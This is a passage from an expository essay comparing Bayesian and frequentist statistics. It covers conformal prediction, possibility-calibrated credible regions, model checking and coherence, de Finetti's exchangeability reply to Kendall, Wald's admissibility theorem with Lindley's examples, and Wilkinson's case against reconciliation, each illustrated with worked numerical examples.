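In the last row, the next reading has the same fault as the others, so the predictions are right even though the estimate of θ is far off. Conformal prediction provides no interval for θ. It also assumes that future readings resemble past ones, so its guarantee fails if the instrument starts to drift.

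The 95% guarantee is an average over data sets and future cases. Suppose half the readings come from an instrument with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 3, and the analyst treats them alike. The conformal interval extends about 4.9 on either side of its midpoint, which covers practically all readings from the first instrument but only 90% from the second. Fong and Holmes show that ranking scores only within a group gives the guarantee for that group, while a hierarchical model can still use data from the other groups to calculate the scores. Each group then needs at least 19 past readings of its own, because with fewer, no value can be ruled out at the 95% level and the prediction set is the whole number line.

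Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, describe this as a division of labour, in which the conformal step secures the coverage and the Bayesian model makes the intervals narrower or better adapted to each case. They also develop a "split" version, in which the analyst fits the model to half of the data and measures its errors on the other half. With 99 points in the second half, the 95th smallest error sets the margin for new predictions. This takes less computation because the model is fitted only once, but the model learns from less data. Such hybrids suit regulators like the US Food and Drug Administration, which require explicit control of error rates even in trials with Bayesian designs. A Bayesian who cares only about coherent belief gains less from them, but can still use them to check the model. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting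 the conformal interval beside the ordinary one, since a large difference is a sign that the model is wrong.

### Calibrating credible regions with possibilities

In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Yang Liu, Jonathan Williams and Jan Hannig propose starting from nested credible regions of every size. The possibility of a parameter value is the largest α for which the 100(1 − α)% region contains it. If a measurement of θ reads 3, the prior is flat and the error has standard deviation 1, the value 3 has possibility 100%, and the value 5, at the edge of the 95.4% interval, has possibility 4.6%. A statement that covers many values has the highest possibility among them, so "θ is above 2", which covers 3, has possibility 100%, although its posterior probability is 84%.

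Possibilities don't have to add up to 1, which helps avoid false confidence. If two satellites' estimated positions coincide and the tracking errors are ten times the collision radius, the posterior probability of a collision is 0.5%, but its possibility is 100%. The possibility of a miss is 99.5%.

If the prior and the model are right, the true parameter value gets a possibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of cases, averaged over the prior. Liu and colleagues want this to hold at every parameter value, and adjust the level of the credible regions until it does. In the one-ball urns, the shortest 50% credible interval fails for half-white urns. The shortest 75% interval is the crude rule, and calibration would relabel it as a 50% interval.

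They search for the right level with an algorithm based on simulated data, because for most models nobody can work it out by hand. In their experiment, uncalibrated credible regions missed too often for some distributions of the parameters and the calibrated ones did not. Calibration takes computing time and makes the regions wider. The guarantee holds even when researchers use a convenient prior that they don't believe, but it still assumes that the model for the data is correct. For the instrument with the wrong standard deviation, x̄ ± 1.96/√n already has exact coverage under the model, so calibration doesn't change it, and its real coverage stays at 67%.

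### Can a coherent Bayesian reject a model?

Bayesians have traditionally objected that model checking has no place in coherent inference. In Mark Schervish's version of the argument, which Gelman and Shalizi quote, a person whose parameter space contains every distribution they are willing to entertain can't reject that space without giving up probability models altogether. If they would entertain others, those belong in the space too, with their own prior probabilities.

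Suppose someone quotes prices from a model but plans to abandon it if a check fails, an event with 5% probability under the model. An opponent who knows the plan can bet now, at the model's prices, on what will happen if the check fails, then reverse those bets at the new prices after a failure. If the opponent also knows which way the prices will move, they are sure to profit if the check fails, and a small side bet on the check itself can secure a profit if it passes.

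Gelman and Shalizi reply, much as Kadane did to Dawid, that nobody can write down all the distributions that might be correct. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", doesn't help, because the posterior then depends heavily on how probable the data are under a hypothesis that nobody has specified. They say most statisticians don't believe their models, so their prior probability for the whole parameter space is 0, not 1. Dawid reached the same position when he proposed treating a forecaster's distribution as provisional. Someone who never agreed to bet at the model's prices can abandon the model without breaking a promise.

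Tempering can preserve some of the coherence of Bayesian updating. With a fixed learning rate, analysing the data in two batches gives the same posterior as analysing them together. But if the analyst re-estimates the rate when the second batch arrives, the calculation has to start again because the first posterior used the old rate.

The reply about belief is a convincing defence of checking, but it limits how a posterior probability can be interpreted. If an analyst gives the model probability 0, a 95% posterior probability calculated from it can't be the analyst's degree of belief that θ lies in the interval. Gelman and Shalizi accept this and describe the prior as a device for stabilising estimates. Readers then need another reason to rely on the 95%, such as evidence that about 95% of intervals made in the same way contain the true value.

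## Does each school need the ideas of the other?

An analyst who checks a model against simulated frequencies and then reports a posterior from it uses ideas from both schools. Kendall claimed that everyone has to use both. His claim could mean that one school's theory has a logical gap that only the other's concepts can fill, that people get better results in practice by borrowing, or merely that the two theories often produce the same numbers. People who argue for reconciliation sometimes establish one of these and then claim another.

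### Kendall's argument

Kendall (1949), in *On the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, argued that the premises of each school have counterparts in the other. According to de Finetti, Kendall thought the schools approach the same problem differently, and he rejected the common opinion that they differ because they deal with different problems. Kendall concluded, as quoted by Podobnik and Živko, that "neither party can avoid ideas of the other" in building and justifying a comprehensive theory.

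Kendall argued that both schools have to justify the product rule, which gives the probability that two things are both true, using equally probable alternatives. Suppose 40 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and 10 of the red balls are also spotted. The probability of drawing a red spotted ball is 10/100, which is the probability of drawing a red ball, 40/100, times the share of red balls that are spotted, 10/40. A Bayesian can take these fractions as the beliefs of someone who has no reason to favour any ball. A frequentist can take them as frequencies in a long series of draws in which every ball turns up equally often.

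That claim is too strong. In any record of past days, the share of days that were wet and windy equals the share that were wet times the share of wet days that were windy. A frequentist can therefore get the rule by counting, whether or not any alternatives are equally frequent. On the Bayesian side, Richard Cox (not the David Cox of the two instruments) derived the rule in 1946. As Podobnik and Živko explain, he assumed that degrees of belief are numbers, that they agree with ordinary logic, and that different ways of reaching a conclusion give the same answer.

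Cox's rules only relate probabilities to one another, so a Bayesian who wants actual numbers again needs equal alternatives. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) measures a person's belief in rain by finding an urn whose fraction of red balls makes drawing one seem exactly as uncertain as rain. The schools therefore share some reasoning, but neither has to accept the other's interpretation of such fractions.

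Kendall also argued that a theory of belief needs an additional axiom, supported by evidence, that links probability to frequency. Without one, it is hard to see why a coin that someone believes to be fair should land heads about half the time.

Frequentists have a similar gap. Their long run is infinite, and for 1,000 tosses of a fair coin they can say only that the share of heads has about a 95% probability of falling between 47% and 53%. If this 95% is itself a frequency over many repetitions of the 1,000 tosses, the same difficulty arises again. Good (1950) remarks in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that the frequency definition looks less objective when restated for a finite number of trials. One traditional solution, Cournot's principle, is to treat events of very small probability as if they won't happen. De Finetti considered this just another way of hiding the gap. He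 compared trying to reach conclusions about probability without starting from beliefs to trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

### De Finetti's reply

De Finetti agreed with Kendall that people form opinions by the same law, Bayes' rule, whether or not the problem is statistical, but he thought the extra axiom was unnecessary. Kendall was also dissatisfied with the usual accounts of independent trials with a constant, unknown probability. De Finetti said he had never understood what a frequentist could mean by the probability of a single trial, and he replaced the idea of a constant, unknown probability with exchangeability.

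For someone with a uniform prior for an urn's white fraction, who puts each ball back after drawing it, two white balls have a probability of 1/3, white then red 1/6, red then white 1/6, and two reds 1/3. The order makes no difference, but the draws aren't independent, because a first white ball raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. De Finetti proved that for any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events, the probability of r successes and n − r failures in a particular order is

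$$\int_0^1 \theta^r (1-\theta)^{n-r}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

for some prior π. Here θ can simply be the long-run share of successes. Anyone who judges that the order doesn't matter is therefore reasoning as if there were an unknown constant chance, and doesn't have to believe that one exists.

This explains why observed frequencies should influence beliefs. After 70 white balls in 100 draws, the person with the uniform prior gives the next ball a 69.6% probability of being white. Someone with a Beta(10,10) prior, who was initially more convinced that the urn was evenly mixed, gives it 66.7%. After 700 white balls in 1,000 draws, the probabilities are 70.0% and 69.6%, although neither person has used an axiom about frequencies.

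In *Frequentistic approximations to Bayesian prevision of exchangeable random elements*, Cifarelli, Dolera and Regazzini (2018) study how quickly such forecasts approach the observed frequencies. With the uniform prior, the gap after n draws is at most 1/(n + 2), or about one percentage point after 100 draws. They treat the observed frequency as a cruder but more convenient substitute for the Bayesian forecast. They calculate the error using the forecaster's own distribution, and they consider it a drawback that other approaches assume a second, "true" distribution.

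So a Bayesian can explain the use of frequencies without borrowing the frequentist concept of probability, and Kendall's claim of a logical need fails on this point. But the explanation depends on a judgment of exchangeability, which may be bad. As long as a person holds that judgment, it determines how their beliefs respond to frequencies, but it doesn't guarantee that their forecasts will match what happens. Dawid's forecaster, who counted rainy days, treated the days as exchangeable, and when the weather was a Markov chain, the forecasts after wet days were 30 points too low.

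De Finetti also objected to Kendall's advice that someone with no knowledge of prior probabilities should give every possibility the same prior probability. Not knowing the temperature, he said, is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same ambiguity arises with the urn. If the prior is uniform for the fraction of white balls, there is a 50% probability that the urn is more than half white. If it is uniform for the chance that two draws are both white, which is the square of that fraction, the probability is 75%. Each prior is a definite opinion, and someone who knows nothing about the urn has no reason to prefer one to the other. De Finetti accepted that someone might reasonably adopt such a prior, as long as they recognised it as an opinion.

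### Frequentist results as results for many people

In the most constructive part of his reply, de Finetti offered a new interpretation of frequentist theory. Frequentists look for conclusions that hold whatever the value of the unknown parameter. De Finetti suggested thinking of these as conclusions that hold whatever anyone believes about the parameter. He called the resulting problems "multisubjective".

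Let r(θ, δ) be the risk of a decision rule δ, meaning its average loss over repeated data when the parameter is θ. Suppose several people have different priors, and person h has the prior ξₕ. Then all of them prefer the rule δ′ to the rule δ″ if

$$\int r(\theta,\delta')\,d\xi_h(\theta) < \int r(\theta,\delta'')\,d\xi_h(\theta) \quad \text{for every } h$$

If the group includes every possible prior, this leads back to the usual theory. An interval rule with at least 95% coverage at every θ also has at least 95% coverage averaged over any prior, so everyone in the group expects it to be right at least 95% of the time. Conversely, if everyone expects this, coverage must be at least 95% at every θ, because for each value the group includes someone certain that θ has that value. Martin (2022) makes the related point in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors,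 I. First results* that frequentist theory concentrates on fixed parameters because priors that put all their weight on one value are the extreme points of the class of all priors.

De Finetti's version also applies to smaller groups. In the one-ball urns, the crude rule is right at least half the time whatever the urns contain, while the narrower central 50% credible interval fails for nearly pure urns. But if everyone in a group is sure that every urn is between 13.4% and 86.6% white, they will all expect the narrower interval to be right at least half the time, however much they disagree about the urns' exact contents.

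The agreement concerns the rule before anyone has seen the data. Suppose one member believes that every urn is 20% white. This person expects the narrower rule to be right 80% of the time, since it is right whenever the ball is red. But if the ball is white, the rule gives 0.5 to 0.866, and this person is certain that it is wrong. De Finetti made the same complaint with his inspector of defective items. His interpretation gives Bayesians a good reason to value frequentist guarantees when people with different opinions must agree on a procedure in advance, but not a reason to use the guaranteed rate as their probability after seeing the data.

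### Do frequentists need priors?

Abraham Wald's work on decision theory seems to show that each school needs the other's ideas. A decision rule is inadmissible if another rule's risk is never higher and sometimes lower. In 1950 Wald proved that, under certain conditions, the admissible rules are essentially the Bayes rules, which minimise average risk under some prior, and limits of such rules. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) finds it remarkable that this result led to a school of statistics that resolutely avoids priors except as a mathematical tool.

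Limits of Bayes estimates are needed even for estimating a normal mean. Under squared-error loss, a Bayesian whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 10 will estimate the mean as 0.99 times the reading. Wider priors bring the factor closer to 1. The usual frequentist estimate, the reading itself, is the limit of these estimates but isn't the Bayes estimate for any proper prior.

Lindley argues for going further by considering how decisions fit together. Suppose the unknown θ is either 0 or 2, and each reading has errors of standard deviation 1. A fair coin decides whether the scientist takes one reading or four. The usual procedure tests θ = 0 with a 5% error rate in both cases. A Bayesian who gives θ = 0 a prior probability of 68% and considers both kinds of error equally bad would instead reject θ = 0 if a single reading is above 1.37 or an average of four is above 1.09.

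| | Rejects 0 when θ is 0 | Fails to reject 0 when θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, one reading | 5% | 36% |
| 5% test, four readings | 5% | 0.9% |
| 5% test, overall | 5% | 18.5% |
| Bayes rule, one reading | 8.6% | 26% |
| Bayes rule, four readings | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Bayes rule, overall | 5% | 14.9% |

Each 5% test is admissible on its own, but together they are inadmissible. With one reading, the 5% test is the Bayes rule for someone who gives θ = 0 a prior probability of 78%; with four readings, that prior probability is 19%. Nobody's prior opinion of θ should depend on the number of readings they get from the coin toss. Lindley concludes that the missing element in Wald's theory is coherence.

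This proves less than it seems to, because a frequentist could find the better rule by minimising the overall rate of missed effects for a fixed overall rate of false rejections, without believing that θ = 0 has a probability of 68%. Wald's theorem establishes an agreement between two lists of rules, in that every admissible rule could have been derived from a prior or a sequence of priors. Admissibility is also a weak standard, because a rule that ignores the data and always estimates the mean as 0 is admissible.

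The theorem does leave frequentists with a choice that mathematics can't make for them. The last of the three steps in Neyman's frequentist programme is to find the rules of action that give the highest measure of "success", and he acknowledged that defining success is a subjective matter outside mathematics. Deciding which of two errors is more important to avoid also depends on the researcher's attitudes. When de Finetti criticised the minimax rule, which makes the largest possible average loss as small as possible, Neyman replied that he and Egon Pearson had never prescribed it. They had offered it for cases in which someone bears the losses from errors and may want to limit the worst outcome.

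Designing a study requires more specific judgments. Suppose researchers want a test with a 5% error rate and a 90% chance of detecting a treatment's effect. They need about 42 patients if the average effect is half a standard deviation of the individual results, and about 263 if it is a fifth of a standard deviation. If they plan for the larger effect and the smaller one is true, their chance of detecting it is only 25%. They are running the study because they don't know the effect, so they have to guess it. Bayarri and Berger see design as a problem where the two schools' ideas naturally come together, because researchers have to average over possible values of the unknown parameters, or choose particular values, before they have any data.

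Frequentists also need to decide which unobserved data to count. Lindley uses the example of a thumb-tack tossed six times that lands point up four times. Suppose the last toss landed point down. If the experimenter had planned six tosses, the standard unbiased estimate of the chance of point up is 4/6, or 67%. If the plan was to stop at the second point down, the unbiased estimate is 80%. The tosses are the same, and so is the likelihood, θ⁴(1 − θ)². Real studies often end because time or money runs out or some of the plants die, so it may be unclear what a repetition would involve. When a frequentist asks a Bayesian, "where did you get that prior?", Lindley suggests the answer, "where did you get that sample space?" (The sample space is the set of all data that could have occurred.)

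Good thought that statisticians should acknowledge such judgments from the start. In his view, a scientific paper that doesn't mention the prior probability of its hypothesis only appears objective, and may lead readers to think the hypothesis more probable than its author does. This is a strong argument that frequentists need judgment, but not that they must express it as a probability distribution over parameters. The researchers planning the trial could choose the smallest effect that would matter to patients without saying how probable it is.

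### Do Bayesians need frequencies?

The most obvious way to use frequencies is to set priors. Reid describes a 2020 household survey in Ohio that estimated the share of people with antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. The posterior mean was 1.3%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 2.7%. The analysis relied on the manufacturers' studies of how often their tests were wrong.

A test's error rates can matter a great deal. Suppose 2.3% of people test positive, and the test detects 90% of those who have antibodies. If it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the true share with antibodies is about 1.5%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the true share is about 0.3%. A Bayesian who guessed the error rates would mostly be reporting that guess. Still, using measured error rates doesn't require a frequentist theory of inference, because a Bayesian can treat the validation studies as data and learn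 from them just as from draws from an urn.

The need is more serious in model checking. Nobody has a prior over every conceivable model, so in practice every Bayesian needs frequency checks like those of Box and Rubin.

Bayarri and Berger go further and propose a frequency standard for Bayesian reports themselves. In repeated practical use of a procedure, they say, the average actual accuracy should be no lower than the average reported accuracy, and ideally the two should be equal. Berger distinguishes four types of frequentism, and the contrast between two of them helps explain why a Bayesian might accept this standard. Procedural frequentism attaches a rate to a rule, such as 95% coverage at every parameter value, which Reid compares to a warranty. Empirical frequentism concerns what happens over actual repetitions, and Berger argues that even subjective Bayesians should accept it.

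The standard allows reports to differ from one data set to the next. A Bayesian with a flat prior reports a probability for the interval between the two uniform readings that varies with the distance between them. These reports average 50%, which is how often the intervals contain the true value. Neyman's constant report of 50% also meets the standard. So the principle can reveal a bad Bayesian procedure, but it gives no basis for choosing between a Bayesian and a frequentist who both meet the standard.

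Reid and David Cox make a similar demand, arguing that procedures whose high-probability regions are badly calibrated will mislead people who use them repeatedly. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of belief. Reid adds that if a single prior could guarantee calibration, the debate would have ended many years ago. As the sum of squares example showed, a Bayesian who insists on calibration may need a different prior for each question.

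Lindley accepts frequencies in a more limited role. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, he says frequency arguments are often useful because probabilities combine by the same arithmetic as proportions in a group. He also recommends scoring people's probabilities against what happened, as in the training of weather forecasters. This scoring uses frequencies to assess the person, but the inference itself still comes from probability alone.

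Good later developed what he called a Bayes/non-Bayes compromise, which uses each school's results to help correct the other's. Suppose a test of whether a mean is exactly zero gives a P value of 0.02, and a Bayesian's prior for the mean, if it isn't zero, is normal with the same standard deviation as one reading. With 100 readings, the data are 1.4 times as probable if the mean isn't zero as if it is. With 10,000 readings and the same P value, they are 6.7 times as probable if the mean is zero. Good proposed multiplying the P value by √(n/100), which leaves 0.02 unchanged for 100 readings and raises it to 0.2 for 10,000. He also used the ratio of these probabilities as a test statistic and calculated how often it would be at least as extreme as the observed value if the mean were zero. A badly chosen prior then makes the test less sensitive but doesn't change how often it rejects a true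 hypothesis.

Good's correction is a useful rule of thumb for translating between the P value and the Bayesian ratio, but it leaves open which one a scientist should want. The two measures nearly agree about an effect in one study and support opposite conclusions in another, so agreement in numbers is a poor basis for reconciliation.

### From a known rate to a belief

Williamson (2013), in *Why Frequentists and Bayesians Need Each Other*, argues that the two approaches are complementary and must be used together if people are to reason correctly with probabilities. They meet most clearly in the step from a rate to a single case. Frequentist theory gives the rate at which a rule is right, but someone who wants to act on one particular interval also needs a principle about belief, such as Ramsey's standard for judging toadstools.

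Coherence alone doesn't require a person's probability for a single case to match the long-run frequency, because they may have reasons to treat the case as unlike the others. But if they know that the long-run share of successes is 95% and regard the case as exchangeable with the rest, it is a theorem that their probability of success must be 95%. A Bayesian can therefore get from the long-run frequency to the single case without a separate frequentist principle, as long as the judgment of exchangeability is sound.

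The judgment can fail once the data are known. After uniform readings of 3.0 and 3.8, for example, the interval between them is certain to contain θ, so it is no longer reasonable to regard it as exchangeable with others of its kind. Williamson's claim therefore seems right about reasoning as a whole. People need frequencies to learn what rates to expect, and they need some account of belief to apply those rates to a case, but it doesn't follow that they need both schools' methods of statistical inference.

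### Refusing the reconciliation

Some statisticians see nothing to reconcile, and their positions are consistent. Von Mises claimed in 1940 that the frequency theory meets every reasonable requirement of logical consistency. He had earlier written that his theory had nothing to do with how probable it was that Germany would again go to war with Liberia. Neyman quoted this remark and approved of the attempt to separate probability from feelings about what is likely. He wanted rules for adjusting actions to observations, which he called "inductive behavior", and someone who wants only such rules does not need a theory of belief. He also said that practising statisticians use confidence intervals because these exactly meet certain needs of applied work.

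*Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* more ambitiously explores how far frequentist testing can go as an account of inference as well as behaviour. *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins on Confidence intervals* (2025) instead treats frequency statistics as strictly descriptive. It quotes the textbook that carries Kendall's name, which calls it "almost axiomatic" that the frequency approach does not measure how credible a hypothesis is. Treating the statistics as descriptive avoids misuse, but it gives a satellite operator no probability that a particular collision will occur.

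Lindley, on the Bayesian side, also denies needing the other school's ideas. He rejects the view that Bayesian statistics is Wald's theory with a prior added. Once the data are known, he argues, only the likelihood and the prior matter, not other data that might have occurred. He compares the change from one view to the other to a scientific revolution in Thomas Kuhn's sense. His position is also consistent, but it depends heavily on the model. Lindley himself says that building a model can't be systematic in the way that inference within it can, and Box and Rubin found frequencies indispensable at the model-building stage.

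In *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, Wilkinson (1977) rejected reconciliation most explicitly. He accepted that the two schools' numerical results converge as data accumulate, so the dispute is about small or moderate amounts of data. He thought frequentists could settle their own differences, mainly between Fisher's and Neyman's followers. But he considered the frequentist and Bayesian views fundamentally incompatible, and said that one or the other "must be untenable as formulated".

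His reason is that, without a prior, data don't support a single probability distribution for the parameter. Suppose a reading of θ is 1 and its error has standard deviation 1. The confidence distribution for θ is a bell curve centred at 1, and it puts 52% of its weight on values more than one unit from zero. But someone interested only in the distance of θ from zero can derive the confidence from the size of the reading, ignoring its sign. If the distance were 1, the size of the reading would be below 1 in 48% of cases, so the confidence that the distance exceeds 1 is 48%. The first calculation has correct long-run rates for θ and the second has them for the distance, yet they give different confidence that the distance exceeds 1. A Bayesian posterior can't give two answers in this way, because all its probabilities come from one distribution.

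Wilkinson accepted the inconsistency as a property of limited data. He allowed a single distribution only where the prior is a known frequency distribution, a case he thought rare, and he rejected priors that statisticians choose for convenience. Bayesians regard the inconsistency as a reason to reject his theory. Calibration cannot settle this disagreement, because Wilkinson's calculations are calibrated and the Bayesian's are coherent.

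His conclusion does rule out one kind of reconciliation, a single set of ordinary probabilities that needs no prior, answers every question about θ and keeps its stated rate for each. It still allows using a posterior to make a decision and frequencies to decide whether to trust the model. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts the same limit and looks for a middle way outside ordinary probability, using possibilities that needn't add up to 100%. For a reading of 1, the claim that θ is more than one unit from zero and the claim that it is within one unit of zero each have a possibility of 100%. This avoids the conflict between 52% and 48%, but only because it favours neither claim.
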